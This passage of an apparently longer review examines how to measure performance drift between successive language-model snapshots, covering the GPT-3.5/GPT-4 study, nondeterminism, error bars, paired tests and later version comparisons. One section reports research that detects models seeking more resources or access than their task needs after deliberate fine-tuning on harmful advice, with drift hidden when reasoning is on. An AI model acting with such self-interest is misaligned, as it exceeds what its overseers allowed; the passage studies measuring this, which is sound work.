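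GPT-4 followed simple formatting instructions about as well in June as in March when they were given one at a time. Its compliance changed by −2 points for adding a comma to each word, +4 for removing quotation marks and −1 for capitalising letters. It did worse in June when two instructions were combined. Its score fell by 24 points for removing quotation marks and adding commas, and by 9.2 points for adding commas and capitalising. In one June response, it put a comma after every character instead of every word. The size of the largest fall depends on a strict rule about capitals.

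For GPT-3.5, the researchers found only small changes, with no consistent direction, so their explanation for GPT-4's behaviour does little to explain GPT-3.5's HotpotQA result. GPT-3.5 may still have become worse at writing the commands that LangChain's parser expected, but the study did not test this separately.

### What counts as getting worse

The distinction between lost ability and changed habits resembles one that psychologists and linguists made long before language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. A child may have the ability a psychological test measures but fail because she does not understand how the question is worded. GPT-4's correct but rejected answer about Cortez and Castro was a failure of the same kind.

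Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests largely on how companies build these models. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat for each update. Companies then regularly use fine-tuning, a cheaper stage of further training, to shape how the model responds. One would therefore expect large changes in behaviour within three months but small changes in ability. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, since it described the June snapshots as fine-tuned to decide when to call a function (an outside tool). But OpenAI did not fully explain how they differed from the March ones, and fine-tuning can have side effects. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, compared fine-tuning in Scientific American to gene editing, where a change made for one purpose can affect something else. The argument makes a loss of ability less likely but does not rule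 it out.

A difficulty with this position is that ability is hard to disprove. If ability means whatever a model can do under some prompt, no number of failed prompts shows that it has gone, and one could report "no evidence of capability degradation" for almost any result. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a stricter definition. A model has a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. The capability is latent if only a special prompt or some other intervention brings it out, and absent if the model would need further training. GPT-4's skill with happy numbers could have been latent in June, but one prompt, tried with and without an instruction to reason, is too little evidence to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor, in slides dated 4 October 2023, wrote that slightly different prompts were needed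 to bring out the capability. A prompt that restored the June version's score to about 84 per cent would have proved their point.

The argument for taking behaviour seriously is that most users see only behaviour. A pipeline sends a fixed prompt and uses whatever the model returns. A published score also describes a model together with a prompt and a scoring rule. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about one testing configuration if it omits how the researchers elicited that capability. They cite work by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which how researchers set up some agent tasks mattered much more than which model version they used.

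Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They write that a frustrated user gains little from hearing that an ability still exists but needs a new prompt, and that software built on the model might break. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made the same point to Scientific American, saying that people learn how to prompt a model and have to learn again when it changes.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about what can be concluded from the scores. Chen and colleagues showed that users of certain prompts got worse results from the June version of GPT-4, but not that the model had become less able to program. The results for the cleaned code suggest it had not. The mathematics results could reflect either a loss of ability or a failure to use it, though the small changes in direct answers make the second more likely.

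### Tests that separate ability from behaviour

A fairer test of ability tries several prompts on each snapshot and compares the snapshots' best scores. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) does this for the two GPT-3.5 snapshots in the HotpotQA test, 0301 and 0613. Each snapshot labelled 174 discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub as toxic or non-toxic, with each of four prompts. From 0301 to 0613, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 6.3, depending on the prompt. The best prompt for 0301 scored 86.8 per cent and the best for 0613 scored 86.2, a difference of one discussion. On this task, the update changed how GPT-3.5 responded to particular prompts but barely changed its best score.

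Their second collection seems to show the same thing more dramatically, but it is less useful because, like the 500 primes, it is unbalanced, which makes accuracy a poor measure of ability. On 1,000 online comments, accuracy fell by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt and rose from 91.5 to 92.8 per cent with the best one. But only 41 of the comments were toxic, so a model that labelled everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9 per cent, higher than either snapshot's score with any prompt.

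Researchers can also separate lost ability from changed habits by removing formatting faults from responses and scoring them again, as Chen and colleagues did for code. Another way is to look at the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that could not answer in the format a test required but may still have shown the relevant competence in its probabilities. This method is often impossible with hosted models because many providers, as Ma and colleagues note, do not reveal those probabilities.

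Chen and colleagues reported none of these tests for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA. Cleaning up the responses afterwards would help less than it did with code, because it can't supply an article that the agent never fetched. A proper test would have run both snapshots with a more tolerant parser and several prompts while OpenAI still served them.

Results from other programs suggest that GPT-3.5 performed much worse in LangChain's agent than it could have. *FireAct* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5, using a ReAct prompt with worked examples, had an exact-match score of 31.4 per cent on 500 HotpotQA questions, compared with 22.8 and 14.0 per cent in LangChain's agent. GPT-3.5 scored 28.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and no searches. Even `text-davinci-002`, the older model in LangChain's demonstration, scored 30.8 per cent on 500 questions when Yao and colleagues ran it with their original prompt.

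*FireAct* appeared in October 2023, when the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` pointed to the June snapshot, 0613. If its score came from that snapshot, then the model that scored 14.0 per cent in LangChain's agent could answer more than twice as many questions in another program. Even then, the June version may have been less able than the March one, because 0301 might have scored higher still with the same prompt. The fall on HotpotQA is good evidence that GPT-3.5's behaviour changed, but whether it also lost ability is unclear.

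### Dated snapshots and the charge of secret changes

People still cite the study by Chen and colleagues for a claim it did not test, that a provider can cause drift without a change of version by altering the machinery behind a pinned snapshot. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) is one example. That can happen, as Anthropic acknowledges for its own service, but the study compared two snapshots with different dates in their names, 0301 and 0613. Differences between them are no evidence that either changed after its release.

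Some early accounts were unclear on the same point. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the researchers had prompted the models through ChatGPT, but they had used the API. Ma and colleagues called the updates to `gpt-3.5-turbo` silent. OpenAI had announced the June update, though it would have seemed silent to a developer who missed the notice.

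The study also did not support a rumour that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save computing costs. OpenAI denied the rumour, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that Matei Zaharia, a co-author of the study, confirmed that the researchers were not suggesting this. To detect an unannounced change, the researchers would have needed to query a single snapshot on different dates and show that its answers had shifted by more than run-to-run variation.

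## How to measure a difference between two snapshots

Before treating a difference between two snapshots as drift, a researcher needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Part of the run-to-run variation is deliberate, because the serving software picks each token at random, favouring the more likely ones. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same text, but with hosted models it often does not.

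The rest of the variation comes largely from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds away each 4 and gets 1,000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a vast number of sums for every token.

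*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the order of the sums varies mainly because the number of requests processed together varies. A server handles several users' requests in one batch to save time, and it splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. One user's answer therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the main cause was the GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, because it has many cores working in parallel and a different one may finish first each time. However, the same calculation on the same batch gives the same result every time.

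Usually the rounding has no visible effect, but it matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, while in another "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. After a switch like this, the model continues from a different word, and the two answers can diverge further.

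Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 responses were identical. The repeatable version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the method. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the results still depend on the type of GPU. Users of a hosted model normally control neither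 the batch nor the hardware.

These small differences can change scores. Yuan and colleagues ran open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9.15 points on AIME 2024, but only 1.04 points on MATH500. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than 3 points, while MATH500 has 500 problems. For a small model that does not write out long reasoning, the standard deviations were 1.71 points on AIME 2024 and 0.83 on MATH500. Most of the variation disappeared when the researchers used higher numerical precision.

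Two outputs can differ in wording but give the same answer. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), the hosted model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote six versions of the same program in 50 runs, and all six scored the same. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, reports that at temperature zero, the number of distinct texts from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was about a quarter of the number of runs. That is about five to seven versions of each text in 20 or 30 runs, and some of those may differ by only a word.

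Final answers vary most when a model uses tools. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that repeating a run changed 0.3 per cent of the chosen options in one task, and 3.8 and 7.2 per cent in two tasks with tools. In a tool-use task about tables, one model gave a different number 49 per cent of the time when a run was repeated. The paper tested different models on different tasks, but its results support the suspicion that much of the 85.2 per cent mismatch between GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers was noise.

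Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need to measure noise, and it is often impossible. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting, but the setting has no effect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero with nine models that offer no temperature control. Claude's repeated answers matched each other no more often than those of the other models.

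### The standard error of a difference

Chance also enters through the choice of questions. If the makers of HotpotQA had collected a different 7,405 questions of the same kind, GPT-3.5 would have scored slightly higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on that larger set. For a share *p* of correct answers to *n* questions, it is

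√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, this gives a standard error of 0.49 percentage points for the March score of 22.8 per cent and 0.40 for the June score of 14.0 per cent. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.63. About 95 per cent of the time, an estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the score fell by 8.8 points, give or take 1.2. The drop is almost 14 times its standard error, so chance is not a credible explanation.

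On a 50-question test, the same two percentages would give a fall of 8.8 points, give or take 15.1, so there could have been no change or even a rise. The table applies the formula to several results from Chen and colleagues' study, including its test of 50 coding problems. The exam figure uses the June score of 82.4 per cent from the paper's text, not the 82.1 in its chart.

| Comparison, March to June 2023 | Questions | Change in points | 95% margin |
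|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA agent | 7,405 | −8.8 | ±1.2 |
| GPT-4, medical exam | 340 | −4.2 | ±5.4 |
| GPT-4, code as written | 50 | −42 | ±16 |
| GPT-4, code after cleaning | 50 | +18 | ±19 |
| GPT-3.5, code after cleaning | 50 | +2 | ±20 |

With fifty problems, this method could show that GPT-4's unedited code had stopped running, because the change was very large, but not that the cleaned code had improved. The fall in the medical exam score is also within its margin of error, but the formula discards useful information here because it ignores that both snapshots answered the same questions.

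### Comparing the answers question by question

The same questions tend to be hard for both versions of a model. An unlucky selection of questions therefore lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels out in the difference between them. A researcher can take advantage of this with a paired comparison, which sorts the questions into four groups according to which versions answered them correctly. Two of these groups are negative flips, which only the older version got right, and positive flips, which only the newer one did.

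Chen and colleagues did not publish these four counts for the medical exam, but we can estimate limits from their other figures. GPT-4's score fell by 4.2 percentage points, so negative flips exceeded positive flips by 4.2 per cent of the questions. GPT-4 changed 12.2 per cent of its answers, so the two kinds of flip together account for at most 12.2 per cent of the questions. The total may be lower, since GPT-4 could have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers.

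| | Right in June | Wrong in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in March** | 78.4 to 82.4% | 4.2 to 8.2% (negative flips) |
| **Wrong in March** | 0 to 4.0% (positive flips) | 9.4 to 13.4% |

GPT-4 therefore gave wrong answers to between about 14 and 28 questions that it had previously got right, and right answers to at most about 14 that it had previously got wrong. The number of new errors could be twice the net loss of 14.

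McNemar's test (1947) uses only the flips. If the two versions were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With few flips, one can calculate the p-value exactly by counting the possible splits. *evalci*, a free library of such tests (Chandrahas, 2026), does this for fewer than 25 flips and uses an approximation otherwise.

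If the exam had 14 negative flips and no positive ones, the p-value would be about 0.0001. With 28 negative and 14 positive, it would be about 0.045. The margin on the 4.2-point fall would be between 2.1 and 3.7 points, compared with 5.4 without pairing. The fall is therefore statistically significant on any split that the published figures allow, but only just at one extreme. Chen and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, eight tasks for each of two models, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that chance produces a significant result somewhere. A p-value of 0.045 would no longer be significant after the usual corrections for this. Chandrahas applied one of these corrections to published scores for nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

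With the cleaned code, GPT-4 solved 26 of the 50 problems in March and 35 in June. This improvement is statistically significant under McNemar's test if, in June, GPT-4 failed at most four of the problems it had solved in March, but not if it failed more.

Published negative flip rates are not always comparable, because researchers calculate them in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of questions, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number that the older model answered correctly. For GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, the first method gives a rate of at least 8.8 per cent and the second at least 39 per cent. *MUSCLE* (2024) examined updates of open models and found that negative flips were more common when the overall improvement was small.

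#### Asking each question more than once

Pairing reduces the noise from the choice of questions, but the model's own randomness remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this randomness is usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points before an unpaired test finds a significant difference. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

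The benefit of sampling more answers to each question soon diminishes. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. In this example, no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

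Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A question that a model gets right 60 per cent of the time contributes 0.6 to an averaged score, but at temperature zero it contributes either 1 or 0. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the smallest achievable variance. Changing the temperature can also alter the average score. For questions with one-word answers, researchers who can see the model's token probabilities can use them instead of repeated sampling.

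### Checking the method on an unchanged model

All these calculations rest on assumptions, such as that random variation on one question is independent of random variation on the next. A null test checks these assumptions by comparing two samples from the same snapshot. The difference in scores should be close to zero, because random changes tend to cancel out. In a mismatch rate they add up instead, so the null test measures how high the rate is when the model hasn't changed, as Chen and colleagues' repeated runs of the opinion survey did.

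Kaplan (2026) makes the most thorough use of null tests for drift in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan wanted to detect changes in a model's tendencies, such as whether it seeks more resources or access than its task needs, and first checked the measuring method. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. The main test of self-interest had 30 questions, each in six wordings, and another language model judged whether each reply was acceptable.

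Each of the 40 versions answered every question twice. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 cases. That is the number expected by chance, since a correct interval misses the true value one time in 20.

A method that never detects a difference would also pass a null test, so Kaplan then created changes of known strength. Kaplan trained each model further on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Kaplan compared each resulting model with the version trained only on correct answers, not with the original model. This separates the effect of the harmful advice from that of extra training, which can weaken a model's refusals even when the advice is good.

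When the judging model scored the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in the comparisons, and the tested models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better judge.

A model that fails one of a question's six wordings will probably fail others, so the six results are not independent. Kaplan calculated the margins by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their wordings, and recomputing the result. The correlation between wordings increased the variance by up to three times. Ignoring such correlation can be a serious mistake on standard tests too. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

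#### The smallest change a test can detect

Kaplan defines a test's resolution as the smallest change it would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, the resolution was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. For a test of 35 harmful requests, with one wording each, it was 11 to 23 points. By the same rule, the 50-problem coding test of 2023 could reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more when scores were near 50 per cent.

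When a test finds no significant difference, readers also want to know how large a change it could have missed, which the resolution alone does not fully show. Kaplan reports this as a bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 per cent interval. With reasoning on, the version of Qwen trained on 75 per cent harmful advice differed from the harmless version by 1.2 points, and the bound was 2.9. With reasoning off, the version trained on 25 per cent harmful advice was 4.7 points worse, and the bound was 9.2. Neither difference was significant, but the second result is consistent with a substantial change.

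Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's medical score barely moved, but with 340 questions and 27.9 per cent of answers changed, the bound on the change could be as wide as about 5 points in either direction.

These calculations did not cover variation between servers. The original Qwen model gave readings that differed by up to about 3 points when it ran on different rented servers. Most of the largest difference disappeared when Kaplan left out replies that took no position, so it may have been partly a fault of the scoring. Server variation is still a concern for anyone who tests a hosted model, because users cannot see which machine responds. Sending each question to both snapshots in turn, on several days, reduces the risk of mistaking a difference between servers for one between models.

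### Drift that disappears when the model reasons

Kaplan also found that the result can depend almost entirely on whether the model reasons before answering. The table shows how much less often each version of Qwen gave the acceptable answer on self-interest than the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
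| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When the harmful share was 75 per cent, a test with reasoning on would have found no drift, although the same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off. In a separate run at the same share, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Measurements of the model's internal state also moved steadily as the harmful share rose.

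Kaplan does not establish why. The harmful training answers contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen behaves when it answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. Part of the effect is due to a ceiling, because with reasoning on, the harmless version gave the acceptable answer about 97 per cent of the time, leaving little room for differences to show. But a ceiling cannot account for a gap of 30 points.

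Kaplan deliberately changed two small open models and did not test hosted models or providers' updates, where the size of the effect may be quite different. Even so, a researcher who tests two snapshots at one reasoning setting has measured drift at that setting only. This matters in practice because providers change the default amount of reasoning from one model to the next.

### Causes and other tasks

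A significance test compares a result with what chance would produce, so it cannot identify the cause of a difference. The 8.8-point fall on HotpotQA would be equally significant whether the June snapshot had reasoned worse or the agent's parser had rejected more of its answers. Adding questions narrows the margin of error but does not remove an error that affects all of them, such as one caused by a server fault or a new default setting. Finding the cause takes experiments that change one part at a time, as Chen and colleagues did when they removed the formatting marks from GPT-4's code.

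The margin of 1.2 points also applies only to the same agent answering questions like those in HotpotQA. It does not measure how GPT-3.5 changed on anything else, and its score on happy numbers rose by almost 18 points between the same two snapshots. Averaging many tasks into one score can hide a large change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested the version of Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice on seven kinds of behaviour. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest worsened by about 18 points.

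## Later comparisons of successive versions

Other researchers tested the March and June 2023 snapshots on tasks that Chen and colleagues had not tried. Again, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 improved while the other got worse, but which one improved depended on the task. Over longer periods, newer versions usually score higher than older ones, but they get many questions wrong that the older ones answered correctly.

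### Sarcasm and medical diagnosis

Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, asked models whether comments from Reddit's politics forum were sarcastic. Half of the 3,406 test comments were sarcastic, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored 59.2 per cent with the March snapshot, 50.0 with the June one and 57.8 with the November one. GPT-4's score rose from 59.9 to 70.1 and then to 71.7 per cent.

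GPT-3.5's June score is exactly what giving the same answer every time would earn, and its F1 score shows that the snapshot did answer "no" almost every time. F1 combines how many of the sarcastic comments a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a comment sarcastic. The snapshot scored 0.002 out of a possible 1, so it found about two of the 1,703 sarcastic comments. Every reply contained a usable "yes" or "no", which rules out the formatting failures that spoiled the HotpotQA comparison. The result looks more like the prime-number test, in which the default guess changed. The March and November snapshots did not differ significantly by McNemar's test, so a researcher who skipped June would have missed the change.

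Fine-tuning almost closed the gap between the June and November snapshots. Gole and Miranskyy trained 0613 and 1106 further on comments from the same forum, and the snapshots then scored 77.6 and 78.1 per cent, a difference of about 17 comments that is not significant by McNemar's test. Without the extra training, the snapshots had differed by 7.8 points. Fine-tuning probably taught both when to answer "yes", which would remove a difference in their defaults. It also changed their weights, so the null result shows that the snapshots were about equally good starting points for this training, but is little evidence of how they compare when used as supplied.

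Li, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Accuracy and Drift in Radiology Diagnosis Please Cases*, gave both models the text of 287 quiz cases from a radiology journal and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. Between the March and June snapshots, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 5.92 percentage points (17 cases) and GPT-3.5's rose by 2.79 (8 cases), according to *ChatGPT-4 shows improvement over GPT-3.5 in text-based imaging cases*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. By McNemar's test, GPT-4's fall would be significant if no more than about 65 cases had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and GPT-3.5's rise only if no more than 12 had.

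The later GPT-4 snapshot also did worse in *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*. The March snapshot correctly diagnosed 29 of 75 cases in July 2023, and the June snapshot correctly diagnosed 19 of the same 75 in August. The researchers ran the second test because their first results were poorer than another group's on the same cases. The fall of 13 percentage points is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a net loss of 10 cases is statistically significant only if at most 20 of the 75 changed between correct and incorrect.

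The radiology group later tested GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 snapshot on 287 cases from the same journal series, expecting it to beat its predecessors. In *Regression in GPT-4 Turbo’s Diagnostic Accuracy for Generating Radiology Differential Diagnoses*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2024) reported 46 per cent accuracy, which they called a regression from published results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Comparing a new result with published ones is less reliable than rerunning both versions, because the scoring may have changed in between. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), for example, corrections to a test of office tasks raised GPT-4's score from 49 to 57 per cent, with no change to the model.

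Longer gaps between tests tend to favour the newer version. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, GPT-4 answered 191 questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. Its accuracy rose from 88.0 to 93.7 per cent with multiple-choice options (p = 0.027) and from 68.1 to 81.7 per cent without them. The paper gives a p-value of 1.00 for the second rise, which is surely a mistake, because McNemar's test cannot give a p-value above about 0.01 with 130 correct answers in the first round and 156 in the second. The questions were public, so the later version may have been trained on them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* also found that newer GPT models did better on radiology cases overall, though results varied widely between studies.

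### Gains and losses that cancel out

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), in *EUREKA*, counted the questions on which a newer model did better or worse than its predecessor. On MMMU, a test of 900 questions that involve images, GPT-4o scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, a gain of about four questions. Results changed on far more questions than that, but gains and losses occurred at similar rates in every discipline and largely cancelled out.

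Some of those changes were noise. The researchers also ran a sample of 150 MMMU questions three times on each model at temperature zero. GPT-4 Turbo's result varied on 10.7 per cent of them and GPT-4o's on 1.3 per cent. Two runs of GPT-4 Turbo would therefore differ on about 7 per cent of questions even without an update.

The largest net loss they found within the GPT family was on Kitab, which asks for all the books by an author that meet a condition, such as a title beginning with a certain letter. Precision here is the share of listed books that meet the condition, and completeness is the share of qualifying books that the model lists. The table counts a query as changed only if the measure moved by at least 10 points.

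| Update | Precision: better / worse | Completeness: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview to GPT-4o | 26.4% / 17.0% | 11.5% / 20.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.1% / 19.1% | 16.8% / 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% / 16.6% | 12.1% / 9.6% |

The books GPT-4o listed were more often of the right kind, but its lists left out more of the books that qualified. Whether this update was an improvement depends on which matters more to the user, wrong titles or missing ones. On each measure, all three updates gave worse results for at least 9 per cent of queries, even when more queries improved than got worse.

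### Predicting lost answers in open-weight models

Outsiders can no longer repeat the GPT comparison in this table, because OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 Turbo preview. Open-weight models avoid this problem because their developers publish the weights, so anyone who has downloaded two versions can keep both and run them on the same machine with the same software. Researchers can also see the probability of every token and the model's internal state.

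*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* uses this access to examine whether it is possible to predict which correct answers an update will lose. The study covers five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all small models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It treats a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the newer model was so much stronger. The table gives results for two of the updates. "Lost" is the number of negative flips out of the questions the older version got right.

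| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 to 3, score | Qwen, lost | Llama 3 to 3.1, score | Llama, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 | 180 of 3,437 | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 |
| HumanEval (code) | +1.2 | 15 of 125 | +6.1 | 17 of 86 |
| MBPP (code) | +2.8 | 40 of 296 | +2.2 | 26 of 257 |

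Llama's score on MMLU-Pro barely changed, but the newer version missed 277 questions that the older one had answered correctly and correctly answered about 259 that the older one had missed. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, so run-to-run variation probably explains little of this. But a model close to guessing can still switch options after a small change in its weights, and on multiple-choice questions the lost answers were concentrated where the older model had been least confident. That pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in code.

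The researchers tried two groups of signals. One measures the uncertainty of a single version, for example through the probability it assigns to its own answer, and the other compares two versions. In the second group, "likelihood drift" measures how much more probable a given answer is under one version than under the other, while further signals compare the versions' probabilities for each next token or their internal states. The researchers scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen lost answer as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one. Random ranking would do this 50 per cent of the time.

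On MMLU-Pro, the newer model's confidence alone ranked the pair correctly 82 to 85 per cent of the time, and other measures of uncertainty added little. On HumanEval, confidence ranked the pair correctly 80 per cent of the time for one update but only 42 per cent, worse than guessing, for another. Adding likelihood drift improved the HumanEval ranking by 21.5 points for Gemma but worsened it by 11.2 for Mistral. On MATH, it helped with three of the five updates and made almost no difference with the other two. Combining several signals seldom worked better than using the best one alone.

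The researchers hypothesise that this is because a multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, whereas an error on any line can make a fluent and confident program fail. Chance may also explain part of the disagreement, because each update lost only 10 to 17 answers on HumanEval, too few to rank signals reliably. Chance is a weaker explanation on MATH, where every update lost more than 100 answers and the best signal still varied.

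These signals are also hard to use because the 82 to 85 per cent on MMLU-Pro applies only to questions that the older version is known to have answered correctly, and a user seldom knows which those are. Without that knowledge, confidence reached only 59 to 63 per cent. The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the older model. In three examples, the better signal identified between 29 and 40 per cent of the lost answers, but overall accuracy clearly improved in only one, by 1.8 points. The older model made its own mistakes on some of the returned questions. The researchers had also chosen the signals after seeing the results.

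### Newer hosted models

Comparisons of more recent hosted models mostly show higher scores, sometimes with a sharp fall on one measure. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), four OpenAI models answered the same 615 questions. Scores rose with each newer model, from 63.9 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7 for GPT-4.1, 84.9 for GPT-5 and 87.2 for GPT-5.4. *AutoLab* (2026) tested four pairs of Chinese models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. Three of the newer versions did better, but Qwen 3.6 Plus scored on average 0.09 lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus. It still did well at developing models (0.88) but fell to zero or nearly zero in three other categories.

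*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) rated models on nine aspects of conversation. GPT-5 scored 2.44 lower (95 per cent interval 1.67 to 3.17) than GPT-4.1 on "advice restraint" (holding back from giving advice). This was the only large fall among the model families compared, and GPT-5.4 recovered most of it. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested whether models could judge how well a document matches a search query. As in the toxicity tests on GPT-3.5, the result depended on the prompt. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0 per cent of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right, but with another it lost only 11.5 per cent. For an update of Gemini Flash from 2.5 to 3.5, the first prompt had the smaller losses, at 4.8 per cent against 11.5. Choosing the better prompt for one model family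 would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for the other.

Other differences persist across prompts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 reviewed about two dozen research papers. When told that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted and asked to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent. Nineteen papers went from acceptance to rejection and none went the other way. A different system prompt narrowed the gap from 80 to 43 percentage points. Opus 5.5 came closer to the requested rate, so this drift may well be an improvement, although the acceptance rate alone cannot show whether it accepted the right papers.

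Answers to moral questions can change just as sharply, although they have no agreed answer key. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) asked models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Answers from version 001 of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1), while those from version 002 favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). The human figure was 0.1. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan adds that neither this study nor other work on drift in deployed models states how small a change it could detect. Values may also shift in a consistent direction over several generations. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more tightly clustered in later releases.

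### Which results get published

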